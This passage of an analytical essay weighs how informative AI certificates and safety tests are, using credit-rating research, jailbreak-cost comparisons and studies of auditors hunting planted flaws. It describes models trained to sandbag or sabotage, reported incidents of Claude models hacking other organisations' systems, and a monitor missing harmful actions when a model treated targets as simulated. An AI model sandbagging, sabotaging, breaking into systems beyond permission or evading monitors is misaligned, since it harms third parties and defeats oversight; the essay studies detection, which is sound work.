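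An excellent company with a strict auditor and an average company with a lenient one would both get clean audits. The number of refusals would help to tell these cases apart, but certifiers don't have to publish it. According to IAS, a certifier must publish its procedures for granting, refusing and withdrawing certificates, and must tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is valid. Other information about a client is confidential unless the client agrees to its release or the law requires it. An outsider therefore can't learn from the required disclosures whether a certifier has ever refused an applicant.

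Withdrawals are easier to see than refusals. The international association of accreditation bodies requires certifiers to upload the details of every accredited management-system certificate to a shared database at least once a month (IAF, 2023). They must keep the certificate's status (active, suspended or withdrawn) there for at least three years after the decision. According to the database's documentation, IAF CertSearch's *Certification Status*, the public can search for suspended, withdrawn, cancelled and expired certificates. The database has no status for refused applications, since a company enters it only when it gets a certificate.

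Coverage is also uneven. In *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, says it will not enforce the upload rule. It warns German certifiers that publishing certificate data without a client's consent may breach their duty of confidentiality, and it lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the particularly sensitive programmes. BSI, by contrast, publishes suspensions in its own client directory. But a company can request its own suspension, so a count of suspensions should include the reasons. ANAB, the American accreditation body, gives reasons when certifiers lose or give up their accreditation, such as "voluntary" or an acquisition. Buyers would benefit from the same information about the companies those certifiers audit.

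All three innocent explanations could apply to the six companies. They are large, and most have long experience of audits, so they could easily have mastered the paperwork. The certificate may separate them from suppliers that have no process for managing AI risk. ISO and the IEC published the standard only in December 2023, so many weaker candidates may not have applied yet. Nothing published rules out lenient auditing either, and, as in Gujarat, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Whichever explanation is right, a buyer can't use the certificate to choose among the six. It could still help the buyer exclude a seventh supplier that isn't certified, but only if uncertified companies tend to be worse, which nobody has measured.

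### When every model gets a high score on a danger test

A uniform result can be bad news in tests of dangerous capability. These tests measure whether a model could help with something harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, so a low score is reassuring. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how developers implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing models. The argument was that a model that can't do well on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a bioweapon.

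For weak models, a low score was good evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability. This argument required no trust in the model's intentions or the developer's safeguards, because a model with the ability would rarely fail a much easier test. Suppose that 95% of models able to give serious help with a weapon score high, and so do 20% of the models that aren't. A low score is then 16 times as likely from a model without the ability (80% compared with 5%). As models in general learn more biology, the share scoring high might rise to 99% and 98%. Low scores almost disappear, and a high score is about as likely from a model that could give serious help as from one that couldn't.

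Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, rose quickly after its release in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

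Hacking tests followed the same course. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-run security testing, told Axios that its AI agents surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". This shows that a capable team can get top scores on the available tests with current models. It doesn't show what an ordinary model can do alone, because Armadin's agents had additional training and help from human experts.

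Slater also told Axios that the field is "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Older tests set isolated tasks, such as a staged hacking puzzle, and a model that solves them all might still fail against a defended company network. Newer tests, including one that the testing laboratory Irregular released in June 2026, cover steps in a real attack, such as reaching a restricted network.

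A test at its ceiling is therefore still good evidence that models can do its tasks. The scores are uniform because the models have mastered something that developers were counting on them not to know, so the test no longer supports the argument that a model is safe because it can't do harm. It doesn't prove that the model can do serious harm either.

Developers can no longer argue that a model cannot do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that they now have to argue that it cannot do them under close supervision and with safeguards in place. That argument needs evidence about the safeguards, which can differ greatly between models of similar ability.

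### The spread in FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published such a comparison in July 2026. It tested four leading models' safeguards against serious misuse under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports each result as the estimated cost for an attacker to find a reliable way past the safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
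| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of at least 240. The difference could be much larger, because FAR.AI found no reliable way past the two strongest models, so $14,000 is only a lower limit for them. The leaderboard therefore can't show which of those two is better protected.

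With a spread this wide, a safeguard test that gives all four models the same result has its threshold set at the wrong level for comparing them. At a threshold of $20, all four would pass, and a buyer might conclude that every leading developer had solved the problem. At $1,000, two would pass and two would fail. The $20 threshold could still exclude a model with no safeguards, but the uniform pass would hide most of the difference that matters to someone worried about a determined attacker.

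Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, yet their models are at both ends of the leaderboard's range. The certificates may still be proper, because an organisation can assess a risk, document it and decide to accept it while its management system conforms to the standard. But a buyer who read the certificates as a sign of strong safeguards would have treated the three companies alike and been badly wrong about at least one.

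Three companies aren't enough to estimate a likelihood ratio, and a comparison also requires companies known not to hold the certificate. CEPA's list doesn't include xAI, but that doesn't prove xAI lacks the certificate.

FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a floor and says that a model with no known failure "is not certified secure". It also published a minimum standard based on defences that developers already use. Failing to meet that standard is strong evidence of a weakness, because other companies have already fixed it, but meeting it is much weaker evidence of safety. The same is true of most minimum standards, and a certificate that everyone passes would mislead fewer buyers if the issuer explained this on the label.

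### Evidence that would settle the matter

The competing explanations predict different results beyond the pass rate. The table assumes that the systems on the market differ in safety, except where all of them have mastered the task.

| | Empty test | Mastery | Minimum standard | Good candidates first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as more companies apply | Stay rare | Stay rare | Stay rare, because unsafe companies don't apply | Rise |
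| Companies without the certificate | About as safe as holders | About as safe as holders | Less safe | Less safe on average |
| Spread among holders on a harder test | Wide | Narrow | Narrow or wide, but all above the minimum | Narrow at first |
| Known-unsafe systems | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Refusals are the easiest of these to publish but among the hardest to interpret. An absence of refusals fits every column at first, so it matters whether it lasts. Suppose 60 ordinary companies apply after the pioneers, and each has a 5% chance of deserving refusal. If the auditors catch every bad applicant, the chance that they refuse nobody is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. No refusals in 60 such applications would therefore be a reason to doubt the auditors, but with only six applications the chance would be 74%. Interpreting the number of refusals therefore requires the number of applicants and an estimate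 of how many deserved to fail.

Auditors can also make a weak applicant fix its faults instead of refusing it. Certifiers should therefore publish how many nonconformities they found, how serious they were and how many applicants withdrew before a decision. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a certificate is good either, since TRUSTe turned away 12% of applicants and its members were still less trustworthy than other sites.

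Calculating a certificate's likelihood ratio requires data on companies without it. If 2% of certified companies and 10% of uncertified ones later have a serious failure, the certificate is useful even though every applicant passed. The comparison should be between companies of similar size that sell similar products. Otherwise, the difference may arise because large companies can afford both better engineers and an audit.

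A harder test gives a quicker answer because nobody has to wait for failures. If systems that all passed the easier test get widely different scores on the harder one, they are not equally good, provided that both tests measure the same property. FAR.AI's results show that not all developers have mastered safeguards against misuse, but they are not evidence of whether the same developers keep good records of their AI risks. Similar scores are weaker evidence of mastery, because the harder test may miss the same problems as the easier one.

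The most direct way to find out is to run the test on systems known to be unsafe. This measures P(pass | unsafe) without having to estimate how many unsafe systems are on the market, which is what the two sides usually disagree about. If the unsafe systems pass too, the test can't detect their faults. Every developer may still have mastered the task and earned the pass, but a buyer would need other evidence to believe it.

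## When the market and the certificate disagree, which one has failed?

Suppose banks stop offering better terms to companies with a good certificate, even though those companies still fail less often than others. On the fifth view, the certificate has failed because people with money at stake no longer use it. On the third view, the certificate still predicts what it should, so the banks are making a mistake.

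Becker and Milbourn's study of Fitch can't settle whether the market or the certificate has failed when the two disagree, because investors relied less on ratings in the industries and years where ratings predicted default less well. After the 2008 financial crisis, however, reliance and accuracy moved in opposite directions.

### More accurate ratings, less trust

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, studied the three large agencies' ratings of bonds from non-financial companies. He compared the years before the crisis (2004 to June 2007) with the crisis itself and the years after it (July 2009 to 2013). He measured accuracy from later defaults and trust from the terms of bank loans, so neither measure depended on the other.

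For the main measure of accuracy, deHaan ordered the bonds from the worst rating to the best, plotted the share of all defaults found so far against the share of bonds counted, and measured the area under the curve. If the ratings are good, nearly all the defaults appear early, which makes the area larger. Random ratings would give about 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give nearly 1.

| | Before | During | After |
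|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.782 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Missed defaults (share of defaulting bonds with an investment-grade rating a year earlier) | 27.1% | 0% | 0% |
| False warnings (share of non-defaulting bonds with a speculative-grade rating) | 41.5% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| Bonds downgraded by more than three steps in a year | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The fall in missed defaults may depend on a few companies. deHaan counts each agency's rating of each bond separately, so a company with ten bonds and three ratings on each would count 30 times if it defaulted. The 27.1% amounts to only about 82 such ratings.

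The evidence on false warnings is mixed. deHaan adjusted for the features of the bonds and companies and found that false warnings rose during the crisis, then fell below their pre-crisis level, but Dimitrov and colleagues found more of them after the Dodd-Frank Act. The area under the curve clearly improved. It is the better test because it depends on how the ratings order the bonds, not on how many they place in speculative grade.

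To measure trust, deHaan used 4,022 loans to companies that had borrowed both before and after the crisis. His equation resembles the yield regression, with an extra term:

ln(spread) = b₁ × rating + b₂ × rating × after + other facts + error

Here "after" is 1 for loans made after the crisis and 0 for earlier ones, so b₂ measures how much the link between ratings and interest changed. With the other facts included, b₁ was −0.13 and b₂ was +0.10. A rating one step better went with a spread about 12% lower before the crisis, but only about 3% lower after it.

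He also looked at loans whose interest rate adjusts automatically to the borrower's financial condition. A lender can tie the rate to a credit rating or to another measure, such as a ratio from the company's accounts. The share of these loans tied to ratings, which averaged 64%, fell by three to four percentage points. This drop was much smaller than the change in spreads, but it is a more direct sign that lenders chose to use ratings less.

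deHaan's explanation is that the agencies' failure on mortgage securities damaged the reputation of their corporate ratings, which carried the same brands and the same letter grades. One of his checks supports this well. If lenders had simply added the same number of basis points to every loan after the crisis, the percentage gap between good and bad ratings would have shrunk with no loss of trust. But the link between spreads and the companies' accounts should then have weakened too, and it held steady or grew stronger. Ratings also regained a little of their influence on spreads from July 2011.

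Another check, comparing Fitch with Moody's and S&P, is less convincing. deHaan expected Fitch to lose less trust because critics blamed it less for the crisis. Fitch's coefficient did shrink by less, from −0.037 to −0.008, compared with −0.128 to −0.044 for the other two. But Fitch lost a larger share of its influence, nearly four-fifths compared with about two-thirds for the others.

The lenders' distrust in 2010 may have been reasonable, because they knew that top-rated mortgage securities had collapsed and couldn't yet know how the latest corporate ratings would turn out. But anyone who judged corporate ratings by lenders' behaviour that year would have rejected the ratings just after they had become more accurate. The accusations against Delve could similarly lead buyers to doubt AI certificates from auditors with no connection to it.

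### Weaker reactions to downgrades

Share prices can also react less to a certificate even when nobody has lost trust in it. A credit default swap is a form of insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. The fee rises when traders think default has become more likely, so investors can use it as a running estimate of the same risk that a credit rating describes.

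*Are Credit Ratings Still Relevant?* (Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai, 2012) examined 4,195 downgrades between 1998 and 2007. Share prices fell by an average of 4.61% over three days when no swaps traded on the company's debt, and by 1.22% when they did. Among companies that had swaps at some point in the period, the difference was smaller, at 2.21 percentage points, but still statistically significant. The researchers concluded that investors had already learned the news from swap prices, which would make the ratings redundant but not false.

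Their published version, *Do Credit Default Swaps Mitigate the Impact of Credit Rating Downgrades?* (Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai, 2019), confirms that swaps weaken share prices' reaction to a downgrade, by 44% to 52%, but gives a different reason. If swap prices had spread the news early, share prices should have reacted least where swap trading was most active. They didn't, according to the Review of Finance's summary, *Do Credit Default Swaps Mitigate the Impact of Credit Downgrades?* Swaps weakened the reaction most where a downgrade most restricts borrowing, such as at the line between investment and speculative grade.

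The more likely explanation is that swaps make a downgrade less harmful. A bank that can insure a loan may keep lending to a downgraded company. Companies without swaps cut their net borrowing by 3.72 percentage points in the year after a downgrade, while companies with swaps cut theirs by 2.28.

A share price therefore reacts both to what a downgrade reveals and to the trouble it causes. If the trouble becomes milder, the price reacts less, even though the rating is as informative as before. Likewise, an AI developer that lost its certificate might lose fewer customers if those customers could insure against failures.

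Redundancy does still occur. Finnerty, Miller and Chen, in *The impact of credit rating announcements on credit default swap spreads*, found that the swap market anticipates rating changes, downgrades better than upgrades. In terms of mutual information, a certificate is redundant for a group of buyers if

I(state; result) > 0 but I(state; result | what the buyers already know) = 0

A large bank may ignore an accurate certificate because it runs its own thorough safety tests on every AI model it buys. If the certifier closed the scheme because such buyers ignored it, small companies that can't afford their own tests would lose their only source of information about which models are safe.

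### Rules that move prices

Prices can also move in response to a certificate that adds no information, if laws or contracts require people to act on it. For example, an American life insurer has to hold more than three times as much reserve capital against a BB bond as against a BBB one, even if it considers them equally safe. This is why deHaan measured trust through bank loans rather than bond prices.

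Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, found a way to separate the effect of such rules from the effect of information. Almost every large American corporate bond had ratings from Moody's and S&P, and some also had one from Fitch. Under the usual rule, the lower rating counted if a bond had two, and the middle one if it had three. When Moody's and S&P fell on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, the bond therefore counted as investment grade only if Fitch rated it investment grade.

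In these cases, yields were about 40 basis points lower if Fitch rated the bond investment grade than if it didn't. Away from the line, where Fitch's rating couldn't change the bond's legal treatment in this way, it had no clear effect on yields. Adding Fitch's rating to the other two also didn't significantly improve predictions of default within a year. Investors who already had two ratings learned little from Fitch's, though its ratings had some value on their own.

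Companies choose when to ask for a third rating, which leaves some doubt about the cause. A rule change at the investment bank Lehman Brothers avoids that problem. Lehman published widely used bond indexes and classed each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. In January 2005 it announced that from July it would use the middle of the three agencies' ratings instead. Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014), in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, studied 57 bonds that the new rule moved from speculative to investment grade.

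No agency had changed its opinion of these bonds, and regulators didn't use Lehman's label. But the bonds' yields fell by 0.21 percentage points more than expected around the announcement, about half the gap between bonds just above the investment-grade cutoff and those just below it. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to insurers and funds whose contracts or internal policies restricted them to investment-grade bonds. Bonds too small to enter Lehman's index gained about as much as the others, so funds that copy the index weren't the only buyers.

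If governments or large companies refused to buy AI from suppliers without ISO/IEC 42001 certification, certified suppliers could charge more even if every audit were a formality. Researchers could detect this by comparing customers with and without such a policy. They could also check whether certified suppliers' prices jump on the day a policy begins. If the audits haven't changed, the jump measures the value of complying with the policy.

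### Four combinations

The bond market provides a case of each combination of accuracy and reaction.

| | Market reacts | Market reacts little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate informative | Ratings in industries where Fitch was weak (Becker and Milbourn) | Corporate ratings after the crisis (deHaan) |
| Certificate adds little or nothing | Lehman's new label for 57 bonds (Chen and colleagues) | Fitch's third rating, away from the investment-grade line (Bongaerts and colleagues) |

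An investigator can use prices to find a certificate's column, but needs a record of later failures to find its row. A weak market reaction may therefore be a useful early warning, but it does not prove that the certificate has failed, so the fifth view is wrong on this point.

Until there is a record of failures, the timing of the market's loss of trust can help show whether the certificate has failed. Lenders turned away from corporate ratings after a scandal over a different product. If they had done so after a series of highly rated companies went bankrupt, their loss of trust would have been much stronger evidence against the ratings.

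### What insurers do about AI

Insurers should have a strong interest in AI certificates, because they pay when a system they cover causes a loss. If organizations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have fewer costly failures, insurers should offer them cheaper cover. No published data appear to show whether insurers do this.

The clearest trend among insurers is towards excluding AI from coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover harm to third parties (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). The wording comes from an insurance organisation called ISO, which is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001. By September it was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*),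 but without the total number of policies, that count doesn't show how common the exclusion is.

Most insurers have no wording on AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). An industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies not designed for autonomous systems. If a policy covers AI only by accident, its premium is unlikely to depend on an AI certificate.

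John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He may be right, but brokers make their money by arranging cover, so they have a reason to oppose exclusions.

An insurer could have good reason to exclude AI for certified and uncertified companies alike even if the certificate were accurate, although the fifth view counts such an exclusion against the certificate. Suppose 1,000 customers use the same model, and each has a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and rarely much more than $16 million. If one fault in the model would affect all of them at once, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance each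 year of a $1 billion bill. Even if certification halved that chance, the bill could still bankrupt the insurer.

The start-up AIUC is trying to link certificates directly to insurance by offering the prospect of insurance for AI agents that meet its standard, AIUC-1. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a blog post that draws on an interview with the company, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million. Neely, who advises businesses on AI governance, argues that "the premium becomes the audit", because an insurer has to price jailbreaks and data leaks.

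The idea has some merit because a certifier that also pays claims loses money on its mistakes, whereas TRUSTe earned a fee from every site it certified and didn't have to compensate users when a site misbehaved. But the incentive depends on the share of the losses the certifier keeps, so it weakens if other insurers take on most of the risk or the policy excludes the most likely failures. AIUC also has an interest in promoting its own standard, so a discount it arranged for certified customers would be weak evidence that the standard works. A discount from insurers with no stake in AIUC-1 would be stronger evidence.

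Insurance claims would be a better test of a certificate than premium discounts. Suppose certified companies pay 20% less for the same cover. The discount is justified if their claims are also 20% lower, but if their claims are the same as everyone else's, insurers are rewarding a certificate that doesn't identify lower-risk companies. No such figures appear to be public for AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001.

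No published study appears to have measured how share prices or customers respond to AI safety results. Nobody can yet place an AI certificate in either column of the table or in any of its rows.

### Harms that prices leave out

Prices can also undervalue an AI certificate, because buyers often don't bear the harm. The most that a buyer with only money in mind will pay for a certified system is

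extra price = (failure rate without − failure rate with) × loss to the buyer

Suppose that 3% of uncertified systems and 1% of certified ones cause a serious accident each year. Each accident does $5 million of damage, of which $200,000 falls on the company using the system and the rest on the public. The certificate is then worth $4,000 a year to the company (2% of $200,000) and $100,000 a year to the company and the public combined (2% of $5 million). If certified systems cost $10,000 more, companies will buy the uncertified ones.

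Courts can make the company pay for some of the harm, but only if the victims discover what hurt them and can prove it, and the company has enough money to pay. A company with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million, whether an accident causes $10 million or $1 billion in damage, so it has no financial reason to spend extra on protection against the larger accident.

Insurance premiums have a similar limit. Neely repeats the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. If a policy pays at most $5 million, its premium won't reflect the other $195 million.

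The new exclusions could make companies care more about certificates. A company whose insurance excludes AI has to pay any damages itself, so it has more reason to find out which systems are safe. Certificates could then affect prices more than before, even if they were no more accurate.

Prices can also hide a certificate's failure. Suppose a certificate once predicted whether a system would leak data, which hurts the customer, and whether it would help with weapons, which hurts other people. If it stopped predicting help with weapons but still predicted leaks, customers would still have good reason to pay for it.

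## Can a failed signal be caught before anyone is harmed?

The third dispute is about when to judge a test. Supporters of the third view would judge it by the failures that follow it. No evidence is better, but for the gravest dangers it comes only after someone has been hurt. Supporters of the fourth view would try the test beforehand on systems deliberately made unsafe, though these artificial faults may not resemble real ones.

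### How little a clean record proves

Suppose n systems hold a certificate and none of them has had a serious failure. The highest failure rate p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Systems without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If ten developers each release one frontier model and a year passes without disaster, the record can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

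Comparing two groups takes even more data. Suppose 1% of certified systems and 2% of uncertified ones fail seriously. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs this many systems in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the difference takes about 2,300 systems per group. Larger differences need fewer, and about 100 per group would be enough to tell 1% from 10%. But the formula assumes that systems fail independently. If 4,600 products run on six underlying models, one fault can affect hundreds of products at once, and the data may be closer to six independent observations than to 4,600.

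Researchers can get a larger sample by counting uses instead of systems, as OpenAI did with replayed conversations, but a low overall rate can still hide a high rate in particular conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during hacking exercises that had internet access by mistake. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but the rate during such exercises may be much higher, because presumably few of the transcripts came from them.

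### Putting unsafe systems through the test

The main alternative is to run the test on reference systems known to be unsafe. AI researchers call them model organisms, after the laboratory animals biologists use to study disease. A developer trains a model to have a particular flaw, such as flattering users or sabotaging code, and examiners then try to find it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers use model organisms because, when misbehaviour occurs naturally, they often don't know the truth they would need to check a test.

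Suppose an evaluator puts ten unsafe systems through a safety test and nine pass. With 95% confidence, the true pass rate for systems of this kind is between about 55% and nearly 100%. If 99% of safe systems pass, the best estimate of a pass's likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, meaning that a safe system is 1.1 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Within the 95% interval, the ratio is at most 0.99/0.55, or about 1.8. The table shows the comparison for other results.

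| Unsafe systems that pass | Plausible pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 1.2 to 5.3 |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 3.2 or more |

Ten systems are enough to discredit a bad test but too few to show that a test is very good. To show that a safe system is at least ten times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, an evaluator would need to test 36 unsafe systems, and all of them would have to fail. The evaluator also has to include safe systems, because otherwise a test that fails everything would look perfect, and must not tell the examiners which systems are which.

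The method works for certificates too. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried it on the government's label for energy-efficient products. Investigators set up four sham manufacturers and submitted 20 invented products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme certified 15 of them, including a computer monitor that it approved within 30 minutes. It rejected two and hadn't ruled on the other three when the investigation ended.

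With 15 approvals in 17 decisions, the plausible pass rate for such products is between 64% and 99%. Even if every honest application succeeded, the label's likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.6. GAO gave the products figures that met the requirements on paper, so this ratio measures how well the programme caught false data. It doesn't cover inefficient products with honest data, or the checks that officials said they made on products already on sale. The programme's controls worked for two products that needed verification by a firm the programme chose, which fits the evidence from Gujarat on who should pick the auditor.

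### How often examiners have caught planted flaws

In four recent studies, researchers planted flaws in models and measured how well examiners found them, with very different results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether examiners could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two models that underperformed on purpose and three honest ones with odd, harmless habits meant to confuse the examiners. After 160 person-hours of investigation, a second team caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than expected from coin tosses.

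Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a much better result on an easier task. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher used its reports to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor's own summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but they didn't stand out in the averages because all five models often misbehaved in milder ways.

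Neither study gives a reliable detection rate. Catching three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate one.

In a larger study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. These figures measure only sensitivity, because the study included no models without a hidden behaviour on which to test for false alarms. The investigator could also make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success.

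Repeated audits of the same model are not independent evidence. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor ran three times on each of 24 medical prediction models and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the paper counts 24 observations and gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. The one flaw the auditor missed was the weakest of its type.

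The success rates in the four studies range from 20% to 100%, largely because the flaws differed in size and in how hard someone had tried to hide them. An auditor's detection rate for obvious sabotage doesn't predict its rate for subtle sabotage, so a certifier who publishes a detection rate should describe the flaws it covers.

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Critics object that a deliberately installed flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Developers usually install a flaw by briefly training a model on a single subject, which can leave detectable traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models trained this way with that of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper concludes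 that these traces are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much detecting a quirk depends on how it was planted. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then trained other models to copy these models' outputs. A tool that interprets a model's internal activity identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but 16.3% of the time in the copies. Models that acquired the quirk during a realistic stage of general training were also among the hardest to interpret.

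Those tools look inside the model, but *AuditBench* suggests that the result also applies to tests that look only at answers. Its best tool, which worked entirely through prompts, succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples.

For its assessment, Anthropic simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and ran the simulation on eight of its released models and on one deliberately trained to cheat at tasks. The cheating model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, which showed that the simulation could detect a model that would carry it out. None of the eight released models did so. But one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to a public code library in the worst of the four real incidents. The simulation therefore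 detected a planted flaw but missed a serious natural one. It may still be a fair test of the one attack it imitates, but a clean result was poor evidence about hacking in general.

The objection that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones weakens good results more than bad results. A test that misses nine out of ten planted flaws will probably do no better with natural flaws, but a test that catches all ten has shown only that it can catch easy cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) likewise treats near-perfect scores on its own easy planted cases as sanity checks, not as evidence of reliability in the real world.

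This reply fails if the planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones, which also happens. Taylor and colleagues point out that a team built their sandbagging models to fool the examiners, and that a model that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch. Planting a flaw through crude training can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published collections of models with planted flaws and found that one common interpretability tool worked worse on models that had lost more of their general ability. They recommend checking that a reference system shows the intended flaw, keeps its other abilities and still writes naturally. An evaluator who skips these checks might discard a good test because it missed a flaw in a damaged model.

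Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each flaw in several ways and not relying on any single model. An evaluator can then report the detection rate for each method and rely on the lowest. Evaluators can also reuse natural failures. Anthropic replayed its real incidents to the monitors meant to catch such behaviour. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Using a real incident removed any doubt about whether the flaw was realistic, but the test came after someone had already been attacked.

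Neither remedy covers flaws that nobody has thought of. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. A collection of reference systems built beforehand would probably have left out that case too.

### Near misses as stand-ins

Air-safety investigators study near collisions because they are much more common than crashes. An AI near miss might be an agent that tries to delete a customer's records but lacks permission. If near misses occur in 10% of certified systems and 20% of uncertified ones, a researcher needs about 200 systems per group to detect the difference, compared with about 2,300 per group for failures that occur in 1% and 2%. The smaller sample is useful only if systems with more near misses also cause more disasters.

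A near miss can also be a prompt that almost works. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply the next time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer instead of recording a single pass or fail. They found that the highest chance among n prompts, p, tends to follow a pattern:

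−ln p = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the test data. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The left side of the equation has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous of 100,000 will work about 13% of the time. A developer could make this forecast even if every prompt in the test had failed on the first try.

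When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming, but too rough to rank two similar models. The method also assumes that future users will write the same kinds of prompts as the testers, so it can use a few hacking exercises to forecast the results of many similar ones, but not the result of one that accidentally has an internet connection.

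Minor misbehaviour is a riskier stand-in for serious misbehaviour than a near miss is, because its causes may be different. Before the incidents, Anthropic had reported milder cases of the same two faults: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a rule and then justifies getting around it. The company measured how often mild forms appeared late in training, and later how often models did something severely harmful in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Both figures are available for four models.

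| Model | Mild biased reasoning (training episodes) | Severe harm (simulated runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% |

Of the four models, the one with the fewest mild cases did by far the worst in the simulation, so anyone who had used the mild rate to choose the safest model would have chosen that one. Four models can't establish a general rule, and their training tasks differed, so their mild rates are not strictly comparable. Anthropic concludes that it is unclear how closely the mild cases are related to behavior in the simulation.

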